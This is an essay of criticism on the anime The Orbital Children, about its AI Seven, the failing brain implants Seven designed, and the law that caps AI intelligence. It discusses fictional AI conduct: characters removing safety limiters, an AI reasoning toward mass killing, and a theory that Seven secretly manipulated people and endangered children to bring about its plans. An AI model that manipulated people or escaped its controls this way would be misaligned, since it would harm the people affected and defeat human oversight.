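# Brain implants and the joining of human and AI minds in Mitsuo Iso's The Orbital Children

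## The film, its director and the AI called Seven

*The Orbital Children* is a Japanese animated science fiction film, about three hours long, that Mitsuo Iso wrote and directed. It came out in early 2022 and is set in 2045, mostly on a space station damaged by comet fragments. Two of the teenagers on board, Touya and Konoha, were born on the Moon and survived early childhood thanks to brain implants designed by an AI called Seven. Seven no longer exists, and the implants are failing and may kill them. The implants also let the pair communicate with a new AI that grew from a copy of Seven, and may be their best means of reaching a mind far more powerful than any human one. It is hard to judge whether this connection makes them stronger or more exposed without knowing what Seven was and why people shut it down.

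### Iso and the making of the film

Iso, born in 1966, made his name as an animator with action scenes in *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) and *The End of Evangelion* (1997). The first series he directed, *Den-noh Coil* (2007), is set in a near future where people wear computerised glasses in everyday life. It won the Nihon SF Taisho, a Japanese science fiction award. He later told the website CollectionDX that after about 30 years he had given up key animation, the drawing of the main poses in a movement, to focus on directing.

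Netflix released *The Orbital Children* worldwide as six episodes on 28 January 2022. Japanese cinemas showed it as two films, the first from the same day and the second from 11 February, so some reviewers call it a series and others a film.

Fuminori Honda, who founded the studio Production +h. to make The Orbital Children, told the anime site Full Frontal that the client had ordered six 20-minute episodes and that Iso's script pushed each one to about 30 minutes. Honda therefore regards the film as a short work that grew. Iso, by contrast, had about six hours of material and tried unsuccessfully to cut it to two. Because time and money were limited, he had to drop scenes he had already storyboarded, including important ones near the end. If the film leaves something about Seven or the implants unexplained, the reason may be that a scene was cut, rather than that Iso chose to leave it out.

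Iso began writing a proposal for the project in early 2014, after the film *Gravity* (2013) convinced him that a space setting alone no longer made a story science fiction. In his first plot, a comet hits the Earth and the only survivors are 50 children on a school trip to a space station, who eventually emigrate to the Moon. Iso came to think of this as a twentieth-century story. He told the Japanese news site Gigazine in February 2022 that there was already plenty of dystopian science fiction, and that he felt it was time to make up a bright future. The finished film keeps the comet, the station and the stranded children, but the characters might now be able to prevent the impact.

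Netflix published an interview with Iso at the time of the release, which the entertainment site We Got This Covered quotes at length. Iso said that older space anime was full of researchers and soldiers, which struck him as "very '20th century'". He expected businesses to open space to ordinary families, so he centred the story on children and covered the station in advertisements. He also called science fiction "basically about predicting the future", but thought that writing only about things that already exist produces something a bit boring. He expected children to use AI in ways that adults do not foresee.

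There is less evidence of Iso's views on hostile AI in particular. The Japanese site Getnews published an interview with him on 11 February 2022, with a headline that includes the question of whether the revolt of AI is a Hollywood wish. Editors usually write headlines, so this one is weak evidence of Iso's opinion, but it fits a contrast that the critic Kevin Cormack draws between American and Japanese films. In *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You*, Cormack sets the murderous machines of *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* against a Japanese tradition that starts with the robot hero Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon. He counts *The Orbital Children* in the second group, though Seven is an awkward fit because its products killed so many people.

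Iso has made no known public statement about the implants. He has publicly expressed hope for technology, so he is unlikely to have meant the implants simply as a warning, but any closer reading has to rely on the story and on critics' interpretations of it.

### Seven and the world it left behind

Seven is no longer operating when the film begins, and viewers learn its history in pieces from characters who disagree about it. According to the fullest summary, the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Orbital Children, The*, Seven designed many technologies that benefited humanity. By 2034, however, its intelligence had shot up to a level it could not handle, and its newer products caused thousands of deaths. People then shut it down. In the film, this last phase is called the Lunatic Seven incident, and the authorities have never disclosed the details. Dupree and Jing (2022), in *The Orbital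 Children Ending Explained*, instead say that the chaos destroyed both Seven and the lunar colony that housed it.

The difference matters because one of the main characters blames the people of Earth for taking Seven away. Both accounts agree on the cause, though. Seven's intellect outgrew its ability to control what it was doing, and people died from using what it made. This is unusual for a film about a dangerous AI, as neither account describes Seven as declaring war on anybody. Although Dupree and Jing use the word "rogue", the events are closer to a catastrophic engineering failure than to the revolt in the Getnews headline.

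The political response was to cap the intelligence of every other AI. UN2, a successor to the United Nations for the age of AI, holds that humans should control how intelligent these systems become. Its laws require intelligence limiters, which keep an AI from growing past a permitted level. Removing any of the 26 limiters without authorisation is a crime. They apply to the small drones that accompany the children as well as to Twelve, the AI that runs the space station. AI systems designed the limiters, so even this safeguard depends on AI. The policy is a problem for anyone who still relies on one of Seven's inventions, because no lawful AI in 2045 is intelligent enough to continue Seven's work.

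Seven also left behind a mass of cryptic data, which people call the Seven Poem although it is not a poem. Most of it remains incomprehensible, but readers eventually extracted the sentence "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately" from one portion. The figure is 1/e, a constant familiar from probability theory, as a percentage rounded to two decimal places, and Iso may have meant this as a joke. Most people in the film's world dismiss the Poem as occult nonsense, but a semi-religious fringe takes it for prophecy.

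The Poem's origin does not settle whether it should be trusted. Seven produced it during the Lunatic phase, when its products were killing people, so a sceptic can reasonably treat it as the output of a broken machine. But Seven was also at its most intelligent then, and a believer can reply that humans should expect not to understand the text. Either way, the deciphered sentence is a poor basis for action, because it contains a number and a call for haste, but no reasons or method.

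John Doe, an international hacker group, argues that overpopulation is driving the environment to collapse, that the collapse will kill everyone, and that killing 36.79% of humanity now would save the rest. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo* (the series' Japanese title), a review of the middle episodes, calls the group a cult of Seven, and Dupree and Jing call it a borderline religious sect. In 2045 companies routinely bring comets close to the Earth to harvest their water and carbon. Drones spray a comet with nanomachines, which multiply into a thin film of computers and engines over its surface, and an AI uses the film to steer the comet. To carry out the killing, John Doe hijacks one such comet, aims it at the Earth and loads a back-up copy of Seven into the film's computers. The AI that grows there is called Second Seven.

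Seven also declared that humanity would have to leave its cradle to survive. The image is from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who called the Earth a cradle in which nobody can live forever. According to /Film's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure About Technology*, the cradle stands for any comfort zone that a society must give up to advance. The review also finds that Iso treats technologies as tools with good and bad sides, all subject to human fallibility. This is true of his version of 2045, where nearly everything dangerous, from the comet to Seven itself, began as something useful.

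### The people on the station

The comet's path passes Anshin, a newly opened space hotel 350 kilometres above the ground. Its name means "safety" or "peace of mind". Anshin is the first station to let minors live in space for a time, and it belongs to Deegle, an American technology company modelled on Google.

Touya Sagami, a resentful and gifted 14-year-old hacker, lives there under the care of his uncle, who runs the station. His childhood friend Konoha Nanase, also 14, is physically weaker and has a medical drone that tracks her heartbeat and breathing. Both are on Anshin to get their bodies used to gravity before they move to Earth. Three visitors from Earth arrive on a promotional trip. Mina Misasa, 14, streams her life online and wants 100 million followers. Her younger brother, Hiroshi Tanegashima, is a space enthusiast who idolises Touya. Taiyo Tsukuba, a polite 14-year-old, secretly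 works for UN2. Nasa Houston, the 21-year-old nurse who looks after the children without liking them much, secretly belongs to John Doe.

Taiyo has come because of Touya's drone, Dakky, whose name is short for "Darkness Killer". Touya has been breaking its intelligence limiters one after another, in the hope of raising an AI as capable as Seven that could repair the implants. This is illegal, and Taiyo means to stop him. (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction swaps the two names in part of its summary and makes Taiyo the one who tampers with the drone. Dupree and Jing have them the right way round.)

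Touya's motives are only partly medical. He repeats John Doe's propaganda and, according to Dupree and Jing, daydreams about turning such an AI on the people of Earth, who he believes have left him and Konoha to die for other people's mistakes. He has even endorsed the Poem's figure of 36.79% on video, and Mina puts the recordings online in a fit of pique. The reviewer at Lost in Anime is lenient, arguing that Touya had probably never spent time with anyone from Earth, so nobody he knew was among the 36.79%. That seems a fair explanation of Touya's attitude, but it also shows why an officer like Taiyo might worry about who raises the next Seven.

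Soon after the visitors arrive, fragments of the comet hit Anshin, knocking out communications and the air supply and cutting the children off from most of the adults. To reach a part of the station that still has power, they have to cross a narrow walkway on the outside of the hull. There are too few proper spacesuits, so Touya and Taiyo go in thin emergency suits and risk decompression sickness. The two boys now depend on each other, but they argue about Seven. Taiyo, who admits to thinking in black and white, holds that Seven was a rogue system that people had to destroy, and he blames it for Touya's present suffering. Touya answers that without Seven he and Konoha would have died as infants, and that the people of Earth took away his future when they destroyed it.

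Taiyo and Touya both accept that Seven's design was flawed and that Touya is alive because of it, but they disagree about what to compare the implant with. Taiyo compares it with a technology that harms nobody, and by that standard Seven failed thousands of times. Touya compares it with having no implant, which for him would have meant an early death. His case for gratitude is strong, but it covers only the few people Seven saved and is no answer to the families of the dead.

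Taiyo soon has to compromise on his principle. Touya restarts Twelve, but micromachines from the comet have spread a glowing pattern across the hull, and the pattern begins to absorb the station's AI. Fighting the pattern takes more intelligence than the law allows a drone. Taiyo consents to the removal of Dakky's limiters on the condition that Dakky merge with Bright, Taiyo's own law-abiding drone. The merged drone, Dark-Bright, clears away many of the micromachines, but too late to save Twelve. It also works out that Second Seven, the mind on the comet, treats "humanity" and "humans" as two separate things. Because Second Seven's priority is humanity, it sees no contradiction in killing more than a third of all humans.

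UN2 sends a ship, supposedly to the rescue, but it is an attack vessel, and it fires a nuclear weapon at the comet with the children still close by. The attack fails. John Doe claims responsibility for the disaster, and Nasa reveals that she is on John Doe's side. The only plan left to the crew and the children is to talk to Second Seven and persuade it to change course. Nasa fights them off and wrecks the antenna they need to contact it. Taiyo, who came to Anshin to enforce the limiters, then gives Dark-Bright permission to remove its last limiter.

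## Depending on an implant that nobody can repair

Touya was breaking Dakky's limiters long before the comet struck, mainly because the implants were failing. He and Konoha are the last of the moonchildren, the film's name for the fifteen children born on the Moon.

### What the implants do

The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, which in the film is too weak for a child to grow up in. TV Tropes' fan-edited page *The Orbital Children* attributes the deaths to weakened bones and muscles, while Lost in Anime mentions a hormonal imbalance caused by growing up in low gravity. Both may be part of one illness, since hormones control the growth of bone and muscle. Nobody has yet been born off the Earth, so Iso was free to invent the details.

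Seven's implant corrects the child's hormones. According to TV Tropes, it also regulates the nerves, the circulation and other systems, which would explain why a faulty one can kill a child rather than merely stunt their growth. The implant doesn't give a moonchild the body of a child from Earth, so Touya and Konoha still have to exercise regularly to prepare for stronger gravity. Anshin suits this because it rotates, so people feel heavier the further they go from its axis.

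The implants were meant to be temporary. They should have dissolved into water and nitrogen, leaving nothing for a surgeon to remove. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the intended time as before puberty, while TV Tropes gives it as during puberty. Either would make sense for a device that Seven had tuned to a small child, because puberty changes the hormones that the device regulates.

The implants only partly dissolved. Dupree and Jing compare them to time bombs that will probably kill both children at puberty. The Encyclopedia states more cautiously that they might kill the pair. The characters believe the fault is a design flaw, although the last episodes raise the possibility that Seven intended it.

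Konoha is in more danger than Touya. Her implant is in worse condition than his, as Lost in Anime notes, and at 14 she looks about ten. When the air runs short after the impact, her heart stops and the two boys have to revive her.

### Fifteen births and two survivors

According to the Encyclopedia, ten of the fifteen moonchildren died before the age of three. The other five received implants, which kept them all alive past that age, but three of the five had died by 2045.

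Touya is probably right that he would have died without Seven, but these figures alone don't establish it. They do look like strong evidence that the implants worked. If the implants made no difference and doctors chose the five recipients at random, the chance that the five children who outlived infancy would be exactly those five is 1 in 3,003, because there are 3,003 ways to pick five children from fifteen. But doctors can only treat patients who are still alive. If Seven finished the design after most of the other ten had died, the recipients may have been the hardiest children, and one or two of them might have lived without implants.

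The Encyclopedia gives no cause for the three later deaths. Another plot summary, which circulates widely online, says that after the three reached puberty, their implants partly dissolved, became toxic and killed them. That version fits the dates well. According to TV Tropes, the authorities banned births on the Moon in 2031, and Touya was the last child born there, so the other three must have been older than him and would probably have reached puberty first.

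If the implants killed the three, Touya and Konoha know what is coming, and more of the users of Seven's device have so far died from it than survived. If the three died of something else, the prognosis for Touya and Konoha is a guess, because no doctor understands the device.

Even in the grimmer version, children with implants who died at puberty had lived about ten years longer than the ten children without them. Touya has already outlived those ten by at least eleven years. He owes these years to the device that may now kill him, so it is hard to call the implant simply a cure or simply a defective product.

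### Who can repair the implants, and who answers for them

Touya and Konoha needed the implants to work when they were small children. By 14 they should have outgrown that need, and now they need someone to make the remains safe. Dupree and Jing explain that no one understands the technology well enough to repair or remove the implants. Shutting Seven down stopped it from killing anyone else, but it also meant losing the only engineer who knew how the implants worked.

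The company that made the implants has gone bankrupt, so the children cannot even get compensation. In *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children*, a conversation between the critics Dupree and Thomas, one of them picks this as a favourite early detail, as a joke about technology companies that slip through loopholes. The bankruptcy also matters to the plot because, with no manufacturer and no new births on the Moon, the only customers for a repair would be two teenagers.

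Touya and Konoha get charity instead of compensation from Deegle, the company that owns Anshin. Touya has to recite a speech to new arrivals thanking Deegle for its free humanitarian assistance and for "valuing people over profits". He understandably resents having to advertise Deegle's help as a gift, when compensation would be something he was owed.

Real patients have been through something similar. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gives partial black-and-white vision to people with an inherited form of blindness. About 350 people had received one by the time the company, which was losing money, began to phase it out in 2019. Second Sight paused technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again, according to Powell and Zhou (2026) in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*. One user, Ross Doerr, says in a recording broadcast on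 the radio programme Science Friday that "lifetime support" means the life of the company. Second Sight merged with another firm in August 2022 to form Vivani Medical, whose main priority is drug implants, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Limited support resumed in 2023 from a remaining stock of external parts, but neither the EU nor the US obliges a manufacturer to keep supplying such a device, according to Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) in *Orphan medical devices*. In *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues propose dedicated funds for long-term support, and secure archives of designs so that other firms can make repairs. A fund would have helped Touya and Konoha, but an archive might not have, because nobody in the film can follow Seven's work, whereas the Argus II was designed by human engineers and others could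 learn to maintain it. The moonchildren also stand to lose their lives, not only their sight as the Argus II users did.

### Technology that the children can take off

All five children on Anshin rely on technology, but most of it is outside their bodies. They wear computers called Smarts, which look like fingerless gloves and turn the palm into a touchscreen. In one version, tiny machines arrange themselves into circuits on the skin. They gradually stop working, much as the implants should have decayed inside the body, but the wearer routinely has a new set printed. The children can give up their drones just as easily. When the station loses its internet connection, Mina panics at losing her audience but is not physically harmed.

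The station's systems are a less comfortable comparison, because everybody on board needs them to breathe. As Dupree and Thomas point out, the emergency shelters lack the spacesuits they should contain, and builders have left supplies in vital escape passages. Later, a bulkhead closes while the comet's micromachines are absorbing Twelve, and it traps Mina with little oxygen. For a few hours, the visitors from Earth depend on faulty machines about as completely as Touya and Konoha have all their lives. The visitors can hope to end that dependence by going home, but the moonchildren will have their implants wherever they go.

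This does not entirely fit the view in /Film that Iso presents technologies as useful but fallible tools. The review mentions the palm computers and the implants together as examples of technology that has become physically part of people's lives, and it finds much of the fun in watching the children cope with the limitations of their equipment. The view is fair for the Smarts and the drones but less so for the implants. People can normally put down a tool that has stopped working, but Touya and Konoha never chose their implants and cannot get rid of them.

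### Touya's case for breaking the law

Touya justifies tampering with Dakky by arguing that the implants will kill him and Konoha unless somebody repairs them, that only an AI as intelligent as Seven could repair them, and that the law forbids such an AI.

This argument has two gaps. First, although Seven designed the implants, a less intelligent mind might still be able to repair them, since people often learn to mend things they could never have invented. Touya could answer that nobody has managed it in the eleven years since Seven's shutdown, and that he doesn't have another eleven years to wait. Second, Seven was highly intelligent and still designed implants that failed to dissolve. If Dakky became as capable as Seven, it might repair the implants, or it might make the same kind of mistake.

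The main argument against Touya is that Seven's products killed thousands of people, and his fantasies of revenge on the Earth strengthen it. Even a judge who sympathised with his medical motive would hesitate to leave him in charge of such an AI.

Touya replies that the ban leaves him and Konoha to die. His objection has some merit. The limiters make everyone on Earth safer, but the ban does particular harm to two children who had no say in it. A government might reasonably decide that the safety justifies that harm. It would still owe the children a serious attempt at a repair, and the law seems to allow one, because removing a limiter is a crime only without authorisation. UN2 could have let its own experts raise an AI under supervision and had it work on the implants. Instead, it sends Taiyo, a boy of Touya's age, to arrest him.

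Touya objects that Earth is sacrificing two people for the safety of everybody else, yet he has endorsed John Doe's plan to drop a comet on Earth, which would sacrifice more than a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. If it is wrong to let Konoha die for the greater good, that plan is wrong too. Dupree and Thomas see Touya as a foil for Seven because he is willing to risk humanity to save one person. This seems right about his feelings for Konoha, but when he talks about people on Earth, whom he has never met, he reasons much as John Doe does.

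His need is therefore a good reason for somebody to remove a drone's limiters, but not for letting him do it alone. Taiyo eventually takes a similar position when he insists that Dakky merge with Bright, though by then he is trying to save the station, not the implants.

### Konoha's calm

Konoha has the same diagnosis as Touya and a worse implant, but she responds in nearly the opposite way. According to Dupree and Jing, she attends her medical check-ups politely, without hope of recovery, and gazes down at an Earth she never expects to set foot on. They find her peace of mind unnatural. Dupree and Thomas suggest that she almost seems to be looking forward to death. They also think she seems the least developed of the five children at first, and that this is partly deliberate.

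Her attitude has some advantages over Touya's. She can do nothing about the implant herself, and accepting this spares her the anger that has made him so hostile to strangers. She also puts nobody else at risk. But she treats her death as certain when the evidence suggests it is only likely, and if Touya shared her view, neither of them would be looking for a repair. Lost in Anime assumes he is working on Dakky largely for her sake, which would mean he is committing crimes to prevent a death she has already accepted.

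It is also unclear how much of Konoha's calm is a response to her illness. She sometimes senses somebody speaking to her and feels vaguely nostalgic. At other times, she hears through her implant what sounds like whales singing in space.

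## How the implants join the children's minds to an AI

TV Tropes explains that the whale song is Seven trying to talk to the two moonchildren through their implants. The original Seven no longer exists, so the one singing by 2045 is presumably a copy. By the end of the film, the implants have carried messages between the children and Second Seven, let Touya and Konoha share an experience inside its mind, and expanded Touya's thinking beyond human limits. The messages alone were enough to turn the comet away, though some critics treat these powers as one.

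### A signal without an explanation

Dupree and Jing mention disembodied voices that only Touya and Konoha seem to notice, and Lost in Anime describes a moment on the Moon's surface when the original Seven tried to communicate with them. The implants could therefore receive a signal years before anyone on Anshin thought of using them, but the children could not understand it. Konoha only heard a sound and felt a vague nostalgia.

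The characters call the link "quantum communication", but the film barely explains it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the AI who says the decaying implants "have enabled quantum communication" begins with "I don't quite understand it, but ...". According to TV Tropes, the signal gets through jamming that would stop an ordinary one.

Engineers use the term for sending delicate quantum states, usually of single particles of light, through a fibre or open air, mostly to share encryption keys. Entanglement, the connection between distant particles that fiction often uses to send messages, cannot carry a message by itself. None of this explains how a half-dissolved hormone regulator could turn a signal from a comet into a sound that a girl hears. The Encyclopedia classes the film as hard science fiction apart from "some mysticism towards the end", and the implant's link to the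 comet is probably a large part of that mysticism.

The film is clearer that the children's link to Second Seven comes from their implants' failure to dissolve on schedule. Had the implants dissolved, nothing would have remained in the children's brains to receive a signal. The same fault, whether or not Seven planned it, also threatens their lives.

The crew would rather have used the antenna, but Nasa has wrecked it. Once Dark-Bright has removed its last limiter, it traps Nasa in a compartment, where she opens the airlock and is lost in space. Dark-Bright then connects to Second Seven through Konoha's implant, so Konoha in effect replaces the antenna. A drone with its limiters in place presumably could not have done this. The call therefore depends on an unrestricted AI and a working piece of Seven's technology, neither of which UN2 would ever have approved.

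### What Second Seven takes into account

Reaching Second Seven is only useful if the children can change its mind, and the obstacle is what the film calls its frame. A frame is the limit of what a mind takes into account when it reasons. Every mind needs one, because nobody can consider everything at once. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related puzzle in AI, the frame problem, which is how a machine can work out what an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact it knows. Iso's version has more to do with ethics, since a frame in the film also determines whose lives a mind takes into account.

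Second Seven's frame of reference includes humanity as a whole but not individual humans. Dupree and Thomas blame this on John Doe, which built the AI from a narrow selection of sources. Their account is compatible with Dark-Bright's discovery that Second Seven distinguishes humanity from individual humans, because an AI can have a separate word for individual people and still have no reason to protect any of them.

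Lost in Anime relates the idea to Japanese society, where people change how they speak depending on whether the listener is inside or outside their family or company, and whether the listener is senior or junior. The review also applies it to Touya, whose frame widened when he got to know the visitors from Earth.

A narrow frame can also be comforting. In an interview cited in Lost in Anime's review of the finale, Iso called fiction a "cradle" that protected him from his negativity about the world. He added that in fiction, people can do something even about problems they cannot solve in reality. So Iso apparently doesn't think everyone should leave every cradle at once, which makes the children's next decision riskier than the film's optimism might suggest.

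### Opening the internet

Lost in Anime argues that the two moonchildren are already inside Second Seven's frame, because Seven made the implants that kept them alive. Second Seven may therefore listen to them, but that doesn't help the billions of people on Earth. Konoha realises that Second Seven still knows only what John Doe has chosen to show it. She thinks of it as a child and proposes connecting it to the internet so that it can learn about everyone.

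The characters object that the internet is full of hatred. In the reply that SlashFilm quotes, they are asked whether children will become good if they see only things "edited to your biases", and whether an unfiltered world will make them bad. Everybody on Anshin eventually agrees to the connection, even though it also removes the last limits on Second Seven's intelligence.

As an argument about children, this has persuaded several critics. According to the Encyclopedia, the film's answer to whether adults should filter a child's education is a plain "No". Ogiue Maniax's *Not a Circle, but a Sphere of ’Em* reaches a similar conclusion. The critic admits to feeling the fear that makes adults shield children, but reasons that nobody can really control how children think, so it is better to help them learn.

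The step from trusting a child to trusting an AI is harder to accept. Children learn about the world over years, among people who love them and can correct them. Second Seven gets all of it at once, and if it draws the wrong lesson, it could act on it with a comet. Dupree and Thomas like the film's message about trusting children, but one of them suspects that a real AI would become "incredibly racist like the Microsoft bot". This is presumably Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. The same critic doubts that the internet shows humanity as it is, because the people who post most are an unusual group. If so, Konoha is replacing John Doe's filter with another filter, though a much wider one.

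The film answers mostly by showing Second Seven read the good and the bad, become more curious, and begin to consider individual humans as well as humanity. This is more believable than it would be for Tay, which largely repeated what people fed it. A mind as capable as Second Seven could treat a hateful post as evidence about the person who wrote it. But intelligence alone does not guarantee a kind conclusion, and a viewer who shares the critics' doubts has no evidence beyond the plot that Second Seven would reach one.

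Experiments on language models give Konoha partial support. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the abusive forum 4chan to the training text of small models. The posts made the models more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards, with the best results when about 10% of the text came from 4chan. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on writing about AI. Their ordinary model picked the harmful option 40% of the time in one set of test scenarios. Filtering out most writing about AI cut this to 22%, while keeping it all and adding examples of well-behaved AIs cut it to 6%. Bad material doesn't have to ruin a model, but these models did best when researchers corrected them later or gave them plenty of good examples. Second Seven gets no such training, unless its conversations with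 the children count as training.

Konoha's best argument may be that giving Second Seven more information could hardly make the immediate danger much worse. The comet is already on its way, UN2's nuclear attack has failed, and Second Seven has concluded from the information it has that it should kill people. This argument would be far weaker for an AI that had not yet threatened anybody.

The gamble succeeds. Second Seven changes the comet's course so that it will break up in the atmosphere, and Dark-Bright docks the abandoned station to the comet to help it burn up harmlessly. The Encyclopedia and TV Tropes both report that the Earth then cools by one degree, which gives humanity some more time to deal with climate change. The Encyclopedia attributes the cooling to vaporised water, while TV Tropes attributes it to a layer of dust.

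The AI, Second Seven, agrees to turn the comet aside in the fifth episode, before Konoha's heart stops and Touya goes in after her. This order of events suggests that a conversation through one implant and a connection to the internet had already persuaded it. Dupree and Jing instead credit the children's journey into the AI's mind, where they teach it empathy.

### Two children inside another mind

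Konoha's heart then stops for the second time in the film. Touya links his implant to hers and, while both are unconscious, finds himself facing what looks like a dark nebula against a blue background. Twelve, the station's AI, is there too, because Second Seven has absorbed it. Twelve tells him that the place is beyond space and time and can't be described accurately in words a human could understand.

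Konoha is close to merging permanently with Second Seven and leaving her body to die, a sacrifice she believes is her destiny. The link lets Touya meet and talk with her when nobody on the station can reach her, but it does not let him change her wishes directly. He has to persuade her, much as he would have had to at her bedside.

With Twelve's help, Touya also begins to think as Second Seven does. TV Tropes describes this as thinking in 11 dimensions and sharing thoughts with "countless adjacent selves". Dupree and Jing take these selves to be versions of the children in other possible timelines, and they report that Seven first reached its great intelligence in the same way. M-theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, has 11 dimensions, and Lost in Anime also traces the idea to it. The other selves might make someone cleverer, though extra dimensions alone would not. If a million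 Touyas could each try a different way of saving Konoha and compare their results, they could quickly find a solution that one boy might never find.

Before that, Touya pleads with Second Seven for the key to saving Konoha, and it answers through Twelve that "it's not important". Lost in Anime considers this the critical moment of the finale and reads it as a clash between the individual and the collective. In this reading, Second Seven may have learned to tell humans from humanity, but it still doesn't understand the value of one human, which is all that matters to Touya.

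Second Seven could also mean something less callous. Twelve is only a rough interpreter, and according to a line quoted on TV Tropes, Seven "cannot explain what is important" in human language, even in matters of life and death, and tries to understand the world only through cause and effect. "Not important" may be Twelve's nearest translation for a mind that doesn't rank things by importance. Or perhaps a mind in touch with countless Konohas sees the death of one as a small change. Second Seven seems equally unconcerned about itself, since its computers are on the comet it has agreed to burn up, though the Encyclopedia says it survives. Lost in Anime notes that Seven and Second Seven both predicted their own deaths and did nothing to prevent them.

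Incomprehension therefore seems a better explanation than contempt. The reply is also a problem for Konoha's theory of education, because by this point Second Seven has had the whole internet to learn from. Its frame now includes individual people, and it has spared billions of them. Yet it still doesn't see why this particular girl should live, so it can evidently take someone into account without caring about them.

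A reader commenting on the finale at Lost in Anime suggests that Touya's refusal to give up on Konoha may have made Second Seven finally understand the value of an individual, but leaves open whether the AI had meant to help humanity all along. Twelve's behaviour is some evidence for the suggestion, because Twelve is part of Second Seven by then and helps Touya look for a way to save Konoha. But that help could equally come from what remains of the station's old AI, whose job was to look after the people on board.

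Touya still wants to save Konoha after his mind is enlarged and he comes to think somewhat as Second Seven does. If greater intelligence led every mind to the same values, he should have started to find her survival unimportant too. This is a short test, because he is connected for only minutes and has a single urgent purpose throughout. A year of thinking alongside countless other selves might have changed his priorities, or made it hard to say which of the selves was Touya.

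Konoha's case is partly similar. She had accepted her death long before anyone used her implant as an antenna, and the link merely offers her a way of dying that feels meaningful. She changes her mind because she realises that Seven cannot predict everything, and because Touya appeals to her to stay and change the future with him. Dupree and Thomas add that Nasa used her last seconds to urge Konoha not to accept the death that seemed fated for her. Konoha is therefore persuaded mostly by a friend and a dying terrorist, neither of whom needs superhuman intelligence to do it.

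### The link and the defibrillator

Meanwhile, others have to look after the children's bodies. The crew carry both of them on stretchers to the Bungee, an observation module that normally hangs from the station on a cord and now serves as an escape pod. Touya has been the group's most capable hacker throughout the disaster, but he cannot even walk during the evacuation, and his enlarged mind would not have helped him if the others had left him behind.

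Konoha's heart stops soon after Dark-Bright uses her implant to reach the comet. The connection may have contributed, but her heart had already stopped once that day, when the air ran short and nobody was using the implant. She also has a weak body and a badly decayed implant, and she has been in danger for several hours, so her heart might have failed without the connection.

Touya's uncle treats her with an automated external defibrillator, a portable machine that checks the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if one could help. Her heart restarts, mostly because of the defibrillator, and she and Touya both wake up. The boys had revived her after the first arrest without help from Second Seven, so restarting her heart clearly didn't require a link between minds.

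The link has a different role in the film, which is to let Touya give Konoha a reason to return to the body that the defibrillator revives. If she had completed her merger with Second Seven, the shock might have restarted the heart of a body she had already left. This explanation depends on the film's idea that a mind can leave its brain. A more sceptical viewer could treat the encounter as something that two unconscious children experienced while the defibrillator saved Konoha.

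That viewer would still have to explain why the implants finally dissolve after the encounter, as they should have done years before, since a defibrillator could not have dissolved them. This is also the part of the rescue that matters most for Konoha's future, because otherwise she would have woken up with the same faulty implant in her head.

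## Whether Seven used the children

The film's last scenes take place six months after the rescue. The comet's remains have cooled the Earth slightly, and many people, mostly young, are moving into space. Mina, who broadcast most of the disaster live, now has 1.6 billion followers, according to TV Tropes, and performs in a crater on the Moon. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports an estimate that 36.79% of the population will emigrate within 50 years, the same share of humanity that John Doe wanted to kill.

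The friends look back on the crisis and suspect that Seven planned it all. As Dupree and Jing retell the theory, Seven arranged the founding of John Doe, Nasa's betrayal and the faults in the implants years in advance. Mina would broadcast the crisis, become an idol and inspire people to settle in space, so the Earth's population would fall without a massacre. Dupree and Jing call this twist "ludicrous", but they think it explains several earlier oddities, especially Nasa's behaviour.

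For Touya and Konoha the theory has a darker side, because it would mean that Seven put their lives in danger on purpose.

### The evidence for a plan

The charge against Seven is that it deliberately made the implants fail so that it would have human channels to its successor, and that it foresaw what the children would do, so their new powers served its ends. The film supports some parts of this charge much better than others.

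Viewers see the implants dissolve after Touya and Konoha meet Second Seven. The timing fits equally well whether Seven built them to last until the meeting or the fault was an accident that Second Seven, or Touya with his enlarged mind, repaired. Viewers have only other people's word that the fault was deliberate. TV Tropes and Dupree and Thomas both report this as fact, but Dupree and Thomas also warn that much of the late explanation comes from "a single, unreliable source", which makes truth hard to tell from misdirection. They presumably mean Nasa, who has lied about her name and job and reveres Seven. Dupree and Jing list the faulty implants among the things the friends piece together afterwards, which would make the deliberate fault a guess.

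There is better evidence that Seven meant the implants to carry messages. The original Seven tried to reach the two children on the Moon, and a device that only regulated hormones would not need a receiver. But this doesn't show that Seven meant the implants for contact with its successor. Second Seven already had human contacts in John Doe, and the crew needed the implants only because a follower of Seven's own Poem had wrecked the antenna. If Seven just wanted a conversation, it could have arranged one far more simply. One could still argue that Seven planned the contact through the implants, because an antenna carries only words, whereas the implants let Second Seven meet two human minds from the inside. That is possible, but nobody in the film can confirm it.

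Seven's record as a forecaster is good. Lost in Anime says the Poem may have been unerringly accurate, and TV Tropes mentions an app that converts it into keywords and probabilities for events in the near future. The famous 36.79% is weaker evidence. Nobody has yet seen it come true, because the estimate is for 50 years ahead. Any steady emigration would eventually reach 36.79%, so the match proves little unless Seven also gave the date. Reaching it in 50 years would also take enormous emigration, roughly 190,000 people every day if about 9.5 billion live on Earth in 2045.

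Henderson (2022), in *The Orbital Children's Rejection of Ecofascist Ideas*, takes the ending to suggest that Seven never wanted a massacre and that humans came up with the idea themselves. The comet's size supports this, since TV Tropes notes that it was too small to kill a third of humanity. But it might still have killed millions, and in the sentence that readers extracted from the Poem, people are to be "eliminated immediately", which fits poorly with 50 years of voluntary emigration. Either John Doe's reading was a bad translation or Seven worded its message very carelessly.

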